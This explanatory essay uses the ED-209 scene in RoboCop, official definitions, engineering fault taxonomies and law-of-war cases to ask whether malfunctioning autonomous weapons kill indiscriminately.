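# Can autonomous weapons be kept from killing indiscriminately when they malfunction?

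## Autonomous weapons and the RoboCop scene

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and ships, and governments have argued in Geneva for more than ten years over whether new law should limit them. One worry is that a faulty autonomous weapon will shoot whoever happens to be near it. A scene in the film *RoboCop* (1987) shows such a fault in enough detail to help analyze this worry.

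In the scene, Dick Jones, a senior executive at Omni Consumer Products, presents a police robot to the board. The Enforcement Droid Series 209, or ED-209, is about two metres tall and has automatic cannons on both sides. To demonstrate its "disarm and arrest" routine, Jones has a junior executive, Kinney, point a pistol at it. ED-209 orders Kinney to put the weapon down and gives him 20 seconds to comply. He drops it almost at once, but the robot does not register this. It announces that 15 seconds remain and keeps counting while Kinney's colleagues push him away from them and technicians struggle to shut the machine down. When the count runs out, ED-209 shoots Kinney and keeps firing long after he must be dead, a failure Jones calls a glitch.

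The machine that malfunctions in this scene is ED-209, not RoboCop, the title character. RoboCop is a human-machine hybrid that the company builds from the remains of a murdered policeman, Alex Murphy. A hidden directive blocks him from acting against senior company officers, and his body seizes up when he tries to arrest Jones. The directive works as the company intended. This is nearly the opposite of ED-209's problem, because RoboCop reliably withholds force in one case, though for a bad reason.

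Ed Neumeier and Michael Miner wrote RoboCop, and Paul Verhoeven directed it. Craig Davies designed ED-209 with an American corporate style in mind, one he thought put looks before function, and he deliberately gave the robot impractical parts. So the scene satirizes a company selling a product and is not evidence of how real weapons fail.

Campaigners and commentators have still cited the boardroom scene. Stop Killer Robots' review of the 2014 remake, *'RoboCop' hits the right messages*, describes both films as portraying a technology prone to malfunction. In the remake, an ED-209 in Tehran kills a boy who is holding a kitchen knife. His death differs from Kinney's more than the review suggests, because the boy really did have a knife and the error lay in what the robot treated as a threat. In The Hill's *'Robocop,' the AI race, and ethics of creating killer robots*, the security commentator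 Morgan Wright drew the lesson that nobody can automate morality and that a human must stay "in the loop". But the boardroom in the original film is full of people, some of them working frantically at the controls. Whether a human in the loop would have saved Kinney depends on what that person could do, and how fast.

### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. To engage a target means to attack it. The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

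The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that the weapon's sensors detect something in the surroundings, and the weapon applies force if the readings fit a general description of a target.

The Geneva wording comes from a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) working under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), already established that setting a weapon's target parameters beforehand does not by itself exclude it from the category of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*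 that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) reproduces the agreed definition, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by the person operating them. The definition is not yet binding. The review conference in November gave the experts two more years and, A News reported, left open whether the eventual instrument will be legally binding.

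The word "identify" was a late addition, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded it as one of the most disputed points of the group's September 2025 session. The wording matters because if the definition covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves, a state can put a person at any one of those steps and argue that its weapon isn't covered.

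A second difference is whether a weapon's intended use affects how it is classed. Shortly before the group adopted the text, In den Bosch said, according to a United Nations machine transcript, that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered wording based on what a system was for, but didn't adopt it. The US directive does consider intent in one provision, which classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone that can hunt by itself, but whose owner means to fly it only by remote control, is an autonomous weapon on In den Bosch's reading, while under the US wording the answer depends on whether it has a mode in which anyone intends it to hunt alone.

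None of the three definitions was written with broken weapons in mind, and Lundgren and Wood object to this. A weapon that "can" select and engage targets is assumed to be working, so a strict reader might conclude that a malfunctioning weapon falls outside the definition and any rule based on it. They would insert "if properly functioning". Either wording would almost certainly cover ED-209, which selected a man and shot him despite its fault. A harder case is a weapon that should wait for a person's approval but fires without it because of a fault. The revised definition excludes this weapon because it cannot attack by itself when working properly. Rules that cover only autonomous weapons would then arguably miss one of the malfunctions people most fear, though the general law on weapons would still apply.

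### What the machine looks for

An autonomous weapon's target profile is the description it matches against its sensor readings. It consists of things a sensor can measure, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal. A profile for a type of military vehicle might combine the vehicle's outline, infrared signature and direction of travel. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator picks the category of target and the weapon searches for members of it. The operator therefore does not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

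ED-209's target profile must be something like "a person holding a gun who has not obeyed". This is a much worse profile than "warship", because a man can drop a pistol in under a second and no longer fit the description, while a warship will still fit its description an hour later. The ICRC's case against weapons that target people rests largely on this instability. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents a person, or that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off. The draft the group was then considering contained no such ban.

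### Who can step in

A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if they watch a weapon that attacks by itself and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if they take no part after activation. Sources differ on what "semi-autonomous" means. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, uses it for on-the-loop weapons. The US directive calls those operator-supervised autonomous weapons and uses "semi-autonomous" only for weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen. The US usage is clearer because it separates choosing a target from being able to call off an attack.

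| Weapon | What sets off the attack | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Weight, contact or proximity | Lay it; usually nobody can intervene afterwards |
| Ship defence gun (Phalanx, Goalkeeper) | An incoming missile or aircraft on radar | Switch it on, watch, and break off if they are quick enough |
| Missile defence (Iron Dome) | An incoming object whose speed and direction mark it as a threat | Watch, with little time to react |
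| Loitering munition that seeks radars (Harpy) | Signals from a radar | Choose the area and the kind of target, then launch |
| Drone that holds a lock | An operator's choice of one particular target | Choose the target; the drone only follows it |

Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, searches for targets, fires, and checks whether it hit, all by itself. More than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. The ICRC notes that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. *Warfare* still classifies Phalanx and Iron Dome as out-of-the-loop weapons, on the ground that a person's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. Both descriptions can be true of the same gun, since its supervisor may have no time to act in a fast engagement.

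Mines are the crudest autonomous weapons, and the ICRC counts them as such, but the US directive excludes them.

The drone with a lock falls outside all three definitions, because a person has chosen the target and the machine only keeps hold of it. The same is true for a group of targets if people chose that specific group. Under the US directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group but "any tank of this model" does not, and In den Bosch drew the same line for the Geneva text. The distinction is less clear than it looks, because the American category of semi-autonomous weapons also includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target only after launch. Crews rely on tactics and procedure to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. If something else is there, the missile may well hit it. A weapon that never counted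 as autonomous can therefore still kill the wrong person through a fault.

### Four questions in one killing

Several things had to go wrong together for Kinney to die, and each calls for a different remedy.

Everyone in the room could see that the man had dropped the pistol, but the film never shows whether ED-209's sensors missed this or whether they detected it and the software continued the countdown anyway. An engineer would look for these two faults in different places.

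However, a recognition error need not kill anyone. ED-209's error does because the robot shoots unless it registers compliance. Its designers could have required it to confirm, at the end of the count, that Kinney was holding a gun before it fired. That would have saved him if the robot had lost track of the pistol, but not if the software had kept reporting a gun that was no longer there. The US directive has a similar requirement that a weapon break off an attack or seek further input from the operator if it cannot complete the attack within the limits its commander intended.

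The technicians standing beside ED-209 had most of 20 seconds to stop it, much more time than a crew has against an incoming missile, and they still failed. ED-209 therefore did not meet the US directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that operators be able to end an attack, even after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Testing should probably have caught the fault, because a suspect dropping his gun when told to is the case the routine exists for and about the first that anyone would try. The film doesn't describe earlier trials, however, so the fault may have been intermittent. Other details suggest carelessness. Jones brings live ammunition into a boardroom for a demonstration, and ED-209 later chases RoboCop to a staircase and falls down it because it cannot manage stairs. Jones eventually admits that he had a guaranteed military sale,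 with years of spare parts to follow, and did not care whether the robot worked.

ED-209 is a police robot in peacetime, and human rights law allows the police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A countdown that ends in automatic fire would be hard to justify under that rule even if Kinney had kept hold of the gun. In war, soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters without warning and without waiting for a threat, so the legal question is whether the person is a fighter, and whether he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. But a weapon built for one setting could end up in the other. Jones expects his robot to go from the streets of Detroit to the army, and the ICRC fears that weapons built to target people in war will be used in law enforcement.

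In war, an opponent also tries to make the machine fail. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, decoys and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. ED-209 faced none of these. Its only target was a man in a well-lit room who was obeying its instructions.

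## What counts as a malfunction

Jones calls what ED-209 did a "glitch", which could mean anything from a loose wire to a badly conceived product. "Malfunction" is nearly as vague. In a narrow sense, it means that some part of a machine has stopped working. In a broader sense, a weapon malfunctions whenever it does something its designers and users didn't intend, whatever the cause. The broad sense is more useful because a weapon can kill bystanders even when all its parts are working. But it covers problems that engineers have to look for in different ways.

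### From fault to failure

Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues gave the usual engineering definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is whatever people judge to have caused the error.

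Suppose a flying munition finds enemy radars by comparing the signals it receives with a stored list. A programmer mistypes a frequency limit, so the list includes some civilian weather radars. This mistake in the list is the fault, and it may have no effect for years, until the munition flies within range of one of those radars. The munition then records an airport's weather radar as an enemy radar, and that false record in its memory is the error. The error is still confined to the computer, and it may stay there if the munition also checks each target against a map of places it must not attack. Without that check, the munition dives at the airport, which is the failure.

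Whether an error counts as a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The team that wrote the signal-matching software would call a wrong label a failure, since their product gave a wrong answer. The team responsible for the whole munition would call it an error they might still have caught.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses "accident" only for failures that harm people unintentionally, or at an unintended time or place. A munition that dives into an empty field has failed without causing an accident. UNIDIR also notes that a system can fail but keep working in a very altered way. This is usually worse for bystanders than a weapon that stops working.

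### Where faults come from

**Broken hardware.** Parts wear out, crack, overheat and get wet. For example, the contacts of a switch in a firing circuit can weld together, so that the circuit stays live after the computer signals the switch to open.

**Software mistakes.** The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, cites an industry average of 15 to 50 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing. Even at the lower rates, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 mistakes. Most would never matter, but some cause failures only under particular conditions. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

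A weapon whose software meets its specification exactly can still attack the wrong people if the specification is wrong. Suppose a target profile describes the hull of an enemy troop carrier, and some of the enemy's armoured ambulances have the same hull. Even if the programmers implemented that profile perfectly, the weapon would attack those ambulances.

In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of writing every rule, so a wrong specification can go unnoticed in the data. The human rights scholar James Dawes (2022), in *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban*, mentions a neural network designed for Pittsburgh hospitals that classed asthma as lowering the risk for pneumonia patients. Asthmatic patients in the records did fare better, but that was because doctors gave them more intensive care.

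**Perception errors in unfamiliar conditions.** Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of a camera trained in the glare of a desert test range that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. The camera and the program both work, but their training did not include fog.

A failure can come from a misunderstanding between operator and machine. In 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The aircraft was otherwise flying normally, but, as Scharre recounts, the pilots misread what it was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. The similar danger with a weapon is that its crew doesn't know which mode the weapon is in, as seems to have happened with an American Patriot air defence battery in 2003.

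**Lost communications.** A remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link cannot receive an order to fire. An autonomous weapon doesn't need such an order, so it can still attack after losing its link, when the operator can no longer stop it. The operator also can't tell it that the situation has changed. UNIDIR's list of causes of failure includes a change, after launch, in the circumstances that justified lethal force. A ceasefire would be one such change.

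An enemy can cause a malfunction by jamming, which drowns out a signal, by spoofing, which supplies a false one, or by hacking, which alters or takes over the software. Scharre adds "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy learns how a weapon reacts and exploits this without touching its software. In a civilian equivalent of spoofing described by Popular Science, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign to make the 3 look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph.

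The US directive covers much the same ground under the term "failure", which the Department of Defense defines to include any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The directive lists the causes as human error, faulty human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, software coding errors, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy actions and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Since coding errors are listed separately, "malfunctions" presumably means equipment that breaks. The directive's "failure" is therefore closer to the ordinary meaning of "malfunction".

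The list doesn't include wrong specifications, so an engineer who used it as a checklist could overlook them. But the list is open-ended, and a weapon that attacks ambulances because of a bad target profile clearly doesn't perform "as intended", even though it performs as designed. The definition may change soon, because in June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. No new text seems to have come out since.

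### Breakdown, poor fit and wrong setting

These causes produce three situations that the word "malfunction" blurs together.

In a breakdown, some part of the weapon, such as a cracked lens or a faulty line of code, does not do what its own specification requires.

In a case of poor fit, every part meets its specification but the design doesn't suit the situation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, they may attack vehicles that nobody chose, and an inspection afterwards would find nothing broken.

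When an operator enters a wrong setting, the weapon follows it. The operator might enter the wrong coordinates for the search area, so that it covers a village. Choosing the wrong mode could be as bad. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in practice. If nothing in the machine enforces that policy, one careless selection could let the weapon attack without a human decision each time.

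A weapon that an operator deliberately sends against civilians is not malfunctioning in any of these ways, because it does what its user wants. Cases where the designer and the user want different things are harder to classify. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator is meant to carry out precision strikes with its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM disputes. If the analysts are right, the drone did what its users wanted but departed from its maker's stated intention. "Misuse" or simply "use" seems a better word for this than "malfunction".

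### Why there are two safety standards

Engineers have separate standards for systems that break down and systems that work as designed but don't suit the situation. The two best-known standards aren't meant specifically for weapons (the US directive refers to a military standard, MIL-STD-882E, instead), but they show why the distinction matters.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, applies to electronic systems that must work correctly to keep something dangerous under control, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. It distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear and damage, from systematic failures, which follow from a mistake and recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail at random, so the standard sets numerical targets. At the most demanding level, a system in continuous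 use must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The rate of failures caused by software mistakes is much harder to estimate, so for these the standard prescribes methods of design, review and testing.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Carmakers needed it because an automatic brake can miss a pedestrian even when nothing in it has broken. The standard covers incomplete specifications, as well as sensors and algorithms that don't perform well enough in some conditions. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or an unusual road layout, that turn these weaknesses into dangerous behaviour. They then try to make the known dangerous scenarios safe enough and to find as many unknown ones as possible.

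Breakdowns and poor fit need different remedies. A spare camera helps if the main one breaks, but not in fog, which obscures both cameras' views. Engineers can recognise a breakdown by comparing the machine with its specification. Poor fit is harder to recognise because the specification itself may be wrong, so engineers have to compare the specification with the world, which contains more situations than anyone can list.

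The standards partly overlap. IEC 61508 counts a mistake in the safety requirements as a systematic failure, so functional safety also covers some wrong specifications. ISO 21448 leaves cyber-attacks to other standards. This is a large omission for a weapon, since an enemy will look for triggering conditions and create them on purpose.

### What a self-check can find

A self-check compares some part of the machine with a known correct value. The computer can confirm that the camera delivers 30 pictures a second, that a voltage is within its limits, or that the stored program has not changed since the factory installed it. This works well for many breakdowns because the designers know the correct values. IEC 61508 defines diagnostic coverage as the share of dangerous hardware failures that automatic tests detect, and engineers can aim for 99 per cent.

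Most cases of poor fit can't be detected this way. When the software misreads a reflection in fog, the camera still delivers its 30 pictures a second, and the program still processes each one as designed. Detecting the mistake would require correct information about what was there, which the recognition software was supposed to provide. The software's reported confidence is not a reliable guide either. Scharre cites an experiment in which neural networks labelled images that looked like static as animals or objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

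People also have difficulty recognizing errors that testing didn't reveal. If testing has shown that a weapon confuses trees with people, its crew can watch for this. Popular Science contrasts this case with one in which an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators for people, an error that never came up in testing. The crew would have no reason to doubt the system until after it had fired.

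Malfunctions vary in how easily a weapon can detect them. A sensor that drifts slowly out of adjustment may pass every self-check, while software that compares new images with its training data can sometimes flag an unfamiliar scene. In fog, a mismatch between radar and camera data may also reveal a problem. A computer can catch some wrong settings, such as an impossibly large search area, but it cannot detect that the operator meant the next valley.

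### The runaway gun

A runaway gun is a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner has released the trigger, for instance because the catch that should hold back the bolt has worn away. It can fire until the ammunition runs out, but the crew can break the ammunition belt or point the barrel somewhere safe. Dawes compares a failing autonomous weapon to a runaway gun to explain why it could be so dangerous, and writes that autonomous weapons have no such safeguard "by definition". This goes too far, because the US definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. But an override only helps if the operator notices the failure and can act before the weapon has done much harm.

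The comparison to a runaway gun also fits some autonomous weapons better than others. Scharre considers several that could use the same seeker to find enemy radars. HARM, an anti-radar missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes, so a faulty seeker has little time to find a wrong target. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it carries only one warhead, so it can hit at most one wrong target. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until its missiles ran out. Only the drone really resembles a runaway gun, and it is worse in one respect, because it can fly in search of more targets.

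Dawes adds that an AI weapon needn't be defective to have this effect. An algorithm that works as designed can repeat the same bad result wherever it runs. A self-check is unlikely to interrupt it, because the algorithm is poorly suited to the situation rather than broken.

A mechanical runaway usually involves one gun, because its neighbours have different amounts of wear. But weapons of the same type normally run the same software, so they all share any mistake in it. When one fault disables several safeguards or many machines at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Scharre contrasts this with human soldiers, who make plenty of mistakes, though thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same one. In the worst case, Scharre argues, a fleet of autonomous weapons could attack its own side across a whole front.

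Weapons that share a fault will fail together only if they meet the condition that triggers it at about the same time. The eight F-22s did, because they crossed the date line together. A fleet spread over several countries might have scattered failures, which would give its owners a chance to ground the rest. An enemy could take that chance away by finding the trigger and using it everywhere at once.

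Shared software also means that one correction can repair the whole fleet. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, the Department of Defense requires proof that its makers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But a hasty correction can introduce a new mistake into every weapon just as quickly.

### Still an autonomous weapon

Lundgren and Wood would add the words "if properly functioning" to the definition because they think a weapon remains autonomous while it is temporarily broken. They would classify a weapon by its design and what it can normally do, not by what it can do at a given moment.

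The addition matters mainly for breakdowns. The existing definitions already cover a weapon with poor fit or a wrong setting, because it can still select and attack targets by itself, even if they are the wrong ones.

### Classifying ED-209

The film leaves room for several explanations of why the countdown went on after Kinney dropped the pistol.

| What may have happened | Fault | Kind of malfunction | Could a self-check find it? |
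|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor that should have seen the pistol fall was dead or frozen | Broken hardware | Breakdown | Probably |
| The software registered the dropped pistol, but a coding mistake kept the count running | Software mistake | Breakdown | Perhaps, if a separate check had compared the two |
| The sensors worked, but the software could not recognise an empty hand in that room | Perception error | Poor fit | Probably not |
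| The specification also required a suspect to stand still, and Kinney's colleagues were pushing him about | Wrong specification | Poor fit | No |
| A technician had left the robot in a mode that ignores surrender | Operator's mistake | Wrong setting | Only if the designers had forbidden that mode indoors |

A dead sensor is probably the least likely of these explanations. ED-209 still found and hit a man who had been moving around the room, so at least some of its sensors were working. Jones called the failure a "glitch", which suggests a coding mistake, but he has a product to sell, and a glitch sounds easier to fix than a design that didn't account for frightened people moving.

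None of the five explanations would account for the long burst after Kinney must be dead. Even a robot that was right to open fire should have stopped when its target fell. The firing mechanism may have jammed, making ED-209 literally a runaway gun, or the guns may have worked perfectly because nobody had written a rule for when to cease fire.

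## What makes killing indiscriminate

Under the laws of war, whether an attack is indiscriminate depends mainly on whether the attacker directed it at a proper military target, with a weapon fit to hit that target. The number of dead doesn't settle the question. A malfunctioning weapon can therefore kill civilians without anyone having made an indiscriminate attack, and an attack can be indiscriminate even if the weapon works perfectly. In everyday speech, "indiscriminate" suggests shooting at anyone within reach. By that standard, Kinney's death was fairly discriminate, because ED-209 picked him out in a crowded room, whatever made it open fire.

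### The treaty rules

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones at all times, and to direct their operations only at military targets. The United States never joined the Protocol, but this duty of distinction binds it as customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states.

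Article 51(4) prohibits three kinds of indiscriminate attack. In the first, the attacker doesn't aim at a specific military target, as when a gun crew shells a town in the hope of hitting a military target somewhere in it. In the second, the attacker uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military target. In the third, the weapon's effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* gives biological weapons as an example of the third kind. An army might release them over enemy troops, but they can then spread to anyone. The ICRC considers the whole definition to be customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states. France voted against Article 51 because it thought paragraph 4 was so complex that it would hamper defence against an invasion, but it made no reservation to the definition when it later joined the treaty.

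These prohibitions apply even to an army that is doing its best with poor equipment. The ICRC (2020) calls them absolute and "not subject to feasibility".

An attack on a proper target can still be unlawful. Under the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b), the civilian harm that the attacker expects must not be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013) that if an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and fifteen people die, the attack was proportionate as long as five deaths would not have been excessive.

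Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military needs into account. In Schmitt's view, an army couldn't lawfully leave an autonomous weapon to find targets alone if the army could spare a surveillance drone that would measurably improve target identification.

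### Bad weapons, bad uses and accidents

A biological weapon is unlawful even when an army uses it only against soldiers. Most weapons are lawful in themselves but can be used unlawfully. Schmitt's example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Scuds were too inaccurate to hit a particular building reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful even though those cities contained military targets. But Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in the open desert, and some did hit very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians.

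Suppose a crew checks a stretch of empty road and fires a guided missile at a tank there, but a steering fin sticks and the missile hits a farmhouse, killing the family inside. The crew has probably broken none of the rules above if it had no reason to expect the fault.

An honest error is not always a defence, however. In June 1998, during its border war with Ethiopia, Eritrea dropped cluster bombs near the Ayder school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. Eritrea said that it had been attacking the town's airport. The Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitration body set up at the end of the war, did not find in its *Partial Award* (2004) that Eritrea had bombed the neighbourhood on purpose. It held Eritrea liable anyway, because Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions against such an error. Two aircraft had hit the wrong place, which made bad luck an unlikely explanation. MyJoyOnline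 reported that the Commission's final ruling put a monetary value on the damage.

If an autonomous weapon hits a school, the army that used it therefore can't end the inquiry just by showing that a circuit board was faulty. Investigators would also want to know whether the army had seen the fault before, how well it had trained the crew, and why it used that weapon so close to a school. The Mekele ruling concerned what one state owed another, which is a separate question from whether any individual is responsible for such deaths.

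### The argument from malfunction

Some critics of autonomous weapons would go further and say that a weapon prone to malfunction is indiscriminate by nature, like a biological weapon. The argument needs three premises:

1. A weapon prone to malfunction will sometimes attack people or objects that its users did not mean to attack.
2. If a weapon sometimes does this, nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or nobody can limit its effects.
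3. A weapon that nobody can direct or limit is indiscriminate by nature, so nobody may use it anywhere.

Only some malfunctions lead to wrong attacks. A torpedo that sinks to the seabed one time in five is unreliable but poses little danger to fishermen. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle once in 500 flights malfunctions much less often but is far more dangerous to civilians. The argument should therefore start from weapons prone to unintended engagements, which a general reliability figure does little to identify.

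The argument's weakest step is from "sometimes attacks the wrong thing" to "nobody can direct it." Schmitt points out that every weapon can malfunction, from catapults to computer attacks, and compares a faulty autonomous weapon to a missile that has lost its guidance. If an occasional stray shot proved that nobody could direct a weapon, rifles would be unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise argues that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

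But "cannot be directed" can't mean that the weapon never hits its target either, because even a very inaccurate weapon sometimes does, and it would then pass the test. A court had to consider such a weapon after the war in Croatia.

### The rockets fired at Zagreb

On 2 and 3 May 1995, Milan Martić, a leader of the breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, had his forces fire Orkan rockets at Zagreb. The rockets killed seven people and injured 214. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him in *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007), and much of its reasoning was about how accurate the rockets were.

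The Orkan is an unguided rocket. Each one used on Zagreb carried 288 small bombs with 420 steel pellets apiece, about 121,000 pellets in all, and scattered them over about two hectares. The rocket becomes less accurate with distance, and at its maximum range of 50 kilometres it can miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction. Martić's forces fired from roughly that far away. They reported aiming at the Ministry of Defence, the Presidential Palace and the airport. They hit only one of these targets, the airport, where one small bomb landed in a car park.

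Little aiming was possible, as a rough calculation shows. A circle with a radius of 1,000 metres covers 314 hectares. If the rockets landed evenly across it, fewer than one in 150 would scatter its bombs over any given spot. Real rockets land more densely towards the middle, so the chance of hitting the ministry would have been somewhat higher.

The judges concluded that the Orkan could not hit specific targets from that range. They therefore considered it irrelevant whether Zagreb contained military targets, and they inferred from the choice of weapon that Martić had directed his attack at the civilian population. On appeal he pointed to another rocket system, but the judges held that its availability did not affect whether the Orkan was indiscriminate. The cluster warheads were not unlawful in themselves. The ICTY's *Rule 61 Decision* (1996), an earlier ruling in the same case, noted that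 no formal provision prohibited cluster bombs in war.

This result followed because an Orkan rocket would very probably miss even without a malfunction, since an error of a kilometre was normal at that distance. A weapon that misses because of faults could presumably fail the same test. A drone that attacked the right vehicle once in 100 flights would be no better than the Orkan. The second premise is therefore true of very unreliable weapons and false of very reliable ones, and the dispute is about the weapons in between.

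### Unlawful everywhere?

A weapon that nobody can direct in a city may still be usable elsewhere. Schmitt argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if, given its intended use, an army could not use it discriminately in any circumstances. A machine that can't tell a civilian from a soldier might still lawfully attack tanks in a remote part of the desert, or warships far from shipping routes. The Zagreb judgment is ambiguous on this point because the judges relied on the range "in this specific instance" but then called the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon" without qualification. Firing the same rocket from much closer at troops in open country might well have been lawful.

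Schmitt's test depends on what the weapon is for, which makes it stricter than it may sound. A weapon built to attack people in cities must be able to tell fighters from civilians there, even if it could theoretically be used in the desert. If an army plans to use an undiscriminating weapon only where there are no civilians, something must keep it there, such as a short range or a programmed boundary.

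Malfunctions cause trouble with this second condition. A Scud that malfunctions comes down once, usually near its path. A drone with a navigation fault might leave the empty desert and search a village until its fuel runs out, and a programmed boundary won't stop it if the boundary relies on the same faulty navigation. The empty desert makes such a drone lawful only if something that doesn't share the fault can keep it there, such as a fuel tank that holds only enough for 20 kilometres when the nearest village is 50 kilometres away.

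The argument from malfunction, then, fails as a general claim. It holds against a weapon that very often attacks the wrong things wherever its owners intend to use it, and probably against one that a single fault could send outside the only area where it is safe to use.

### Weapons that nobody can predict

Schmitt was replying to Human Rights Watch, whose 2012 report *Losing Humanity* claimed that fully autonomous weapons could not sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians. That claim is partly a prediction about technology. Opponents of autonomous weapons also have an argument that depends less on how good the sensors become.

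Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, argues that machine learning systems respond to countless features of their surroundings and may reach a goal in ways their designers never foresaw. Their choices can't be fully predicted or explained in advance, though Castellanos-Jankiewicz takes Article 57 to require that they can be. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons outright. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control, which it says requires predictability and reliability, among other things.

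Unpredictability is a different problem from a high failure rate. If a commander knows that two munitions in 100 go astray and that the strays land within a kilometre, the commander can pick a place where a stray would do little harm. If nobody knows how often the munitions fail, or what they do when they fail, the commander can't judge what civilian harm to expect, and so can't weigh it against the military advantage. This seems to be the best legal argument against faulty autonomous weapons, because an army could break the law by launching one even if nothing went wrong.

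One reply is that nobody can explain every choice a human soldier makes either. Schmitt writes that the law requires only what is reasonable of people and machines, not perfection. Knowing how often a system chooses wrongly may be enough, even if nobody can explain a particular choice, provided that someone has measured the error rate under realistic conditions. Commanders can also limit the effects of a weapon whose choices they can't predict. The law bans weapons whose effects can't be limited, and the ICRC associates this ban with weapons that are uncontrollable "in time and space". A munition with one small warhead and ten minutes of fuel is controllable in that sense, even if its software behaves unpredictably.

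The critics' call for new rules suggests that they have some doubt about the existing ones. If existing law already prohibited every unpredictable weapon, a new treaty would add little but clarity. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons would prohibit using these weapons when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. This largely restates the existing rule, but the word "anticipated" makes it clearer that not knowing how a weapon can fail is a legal problem.

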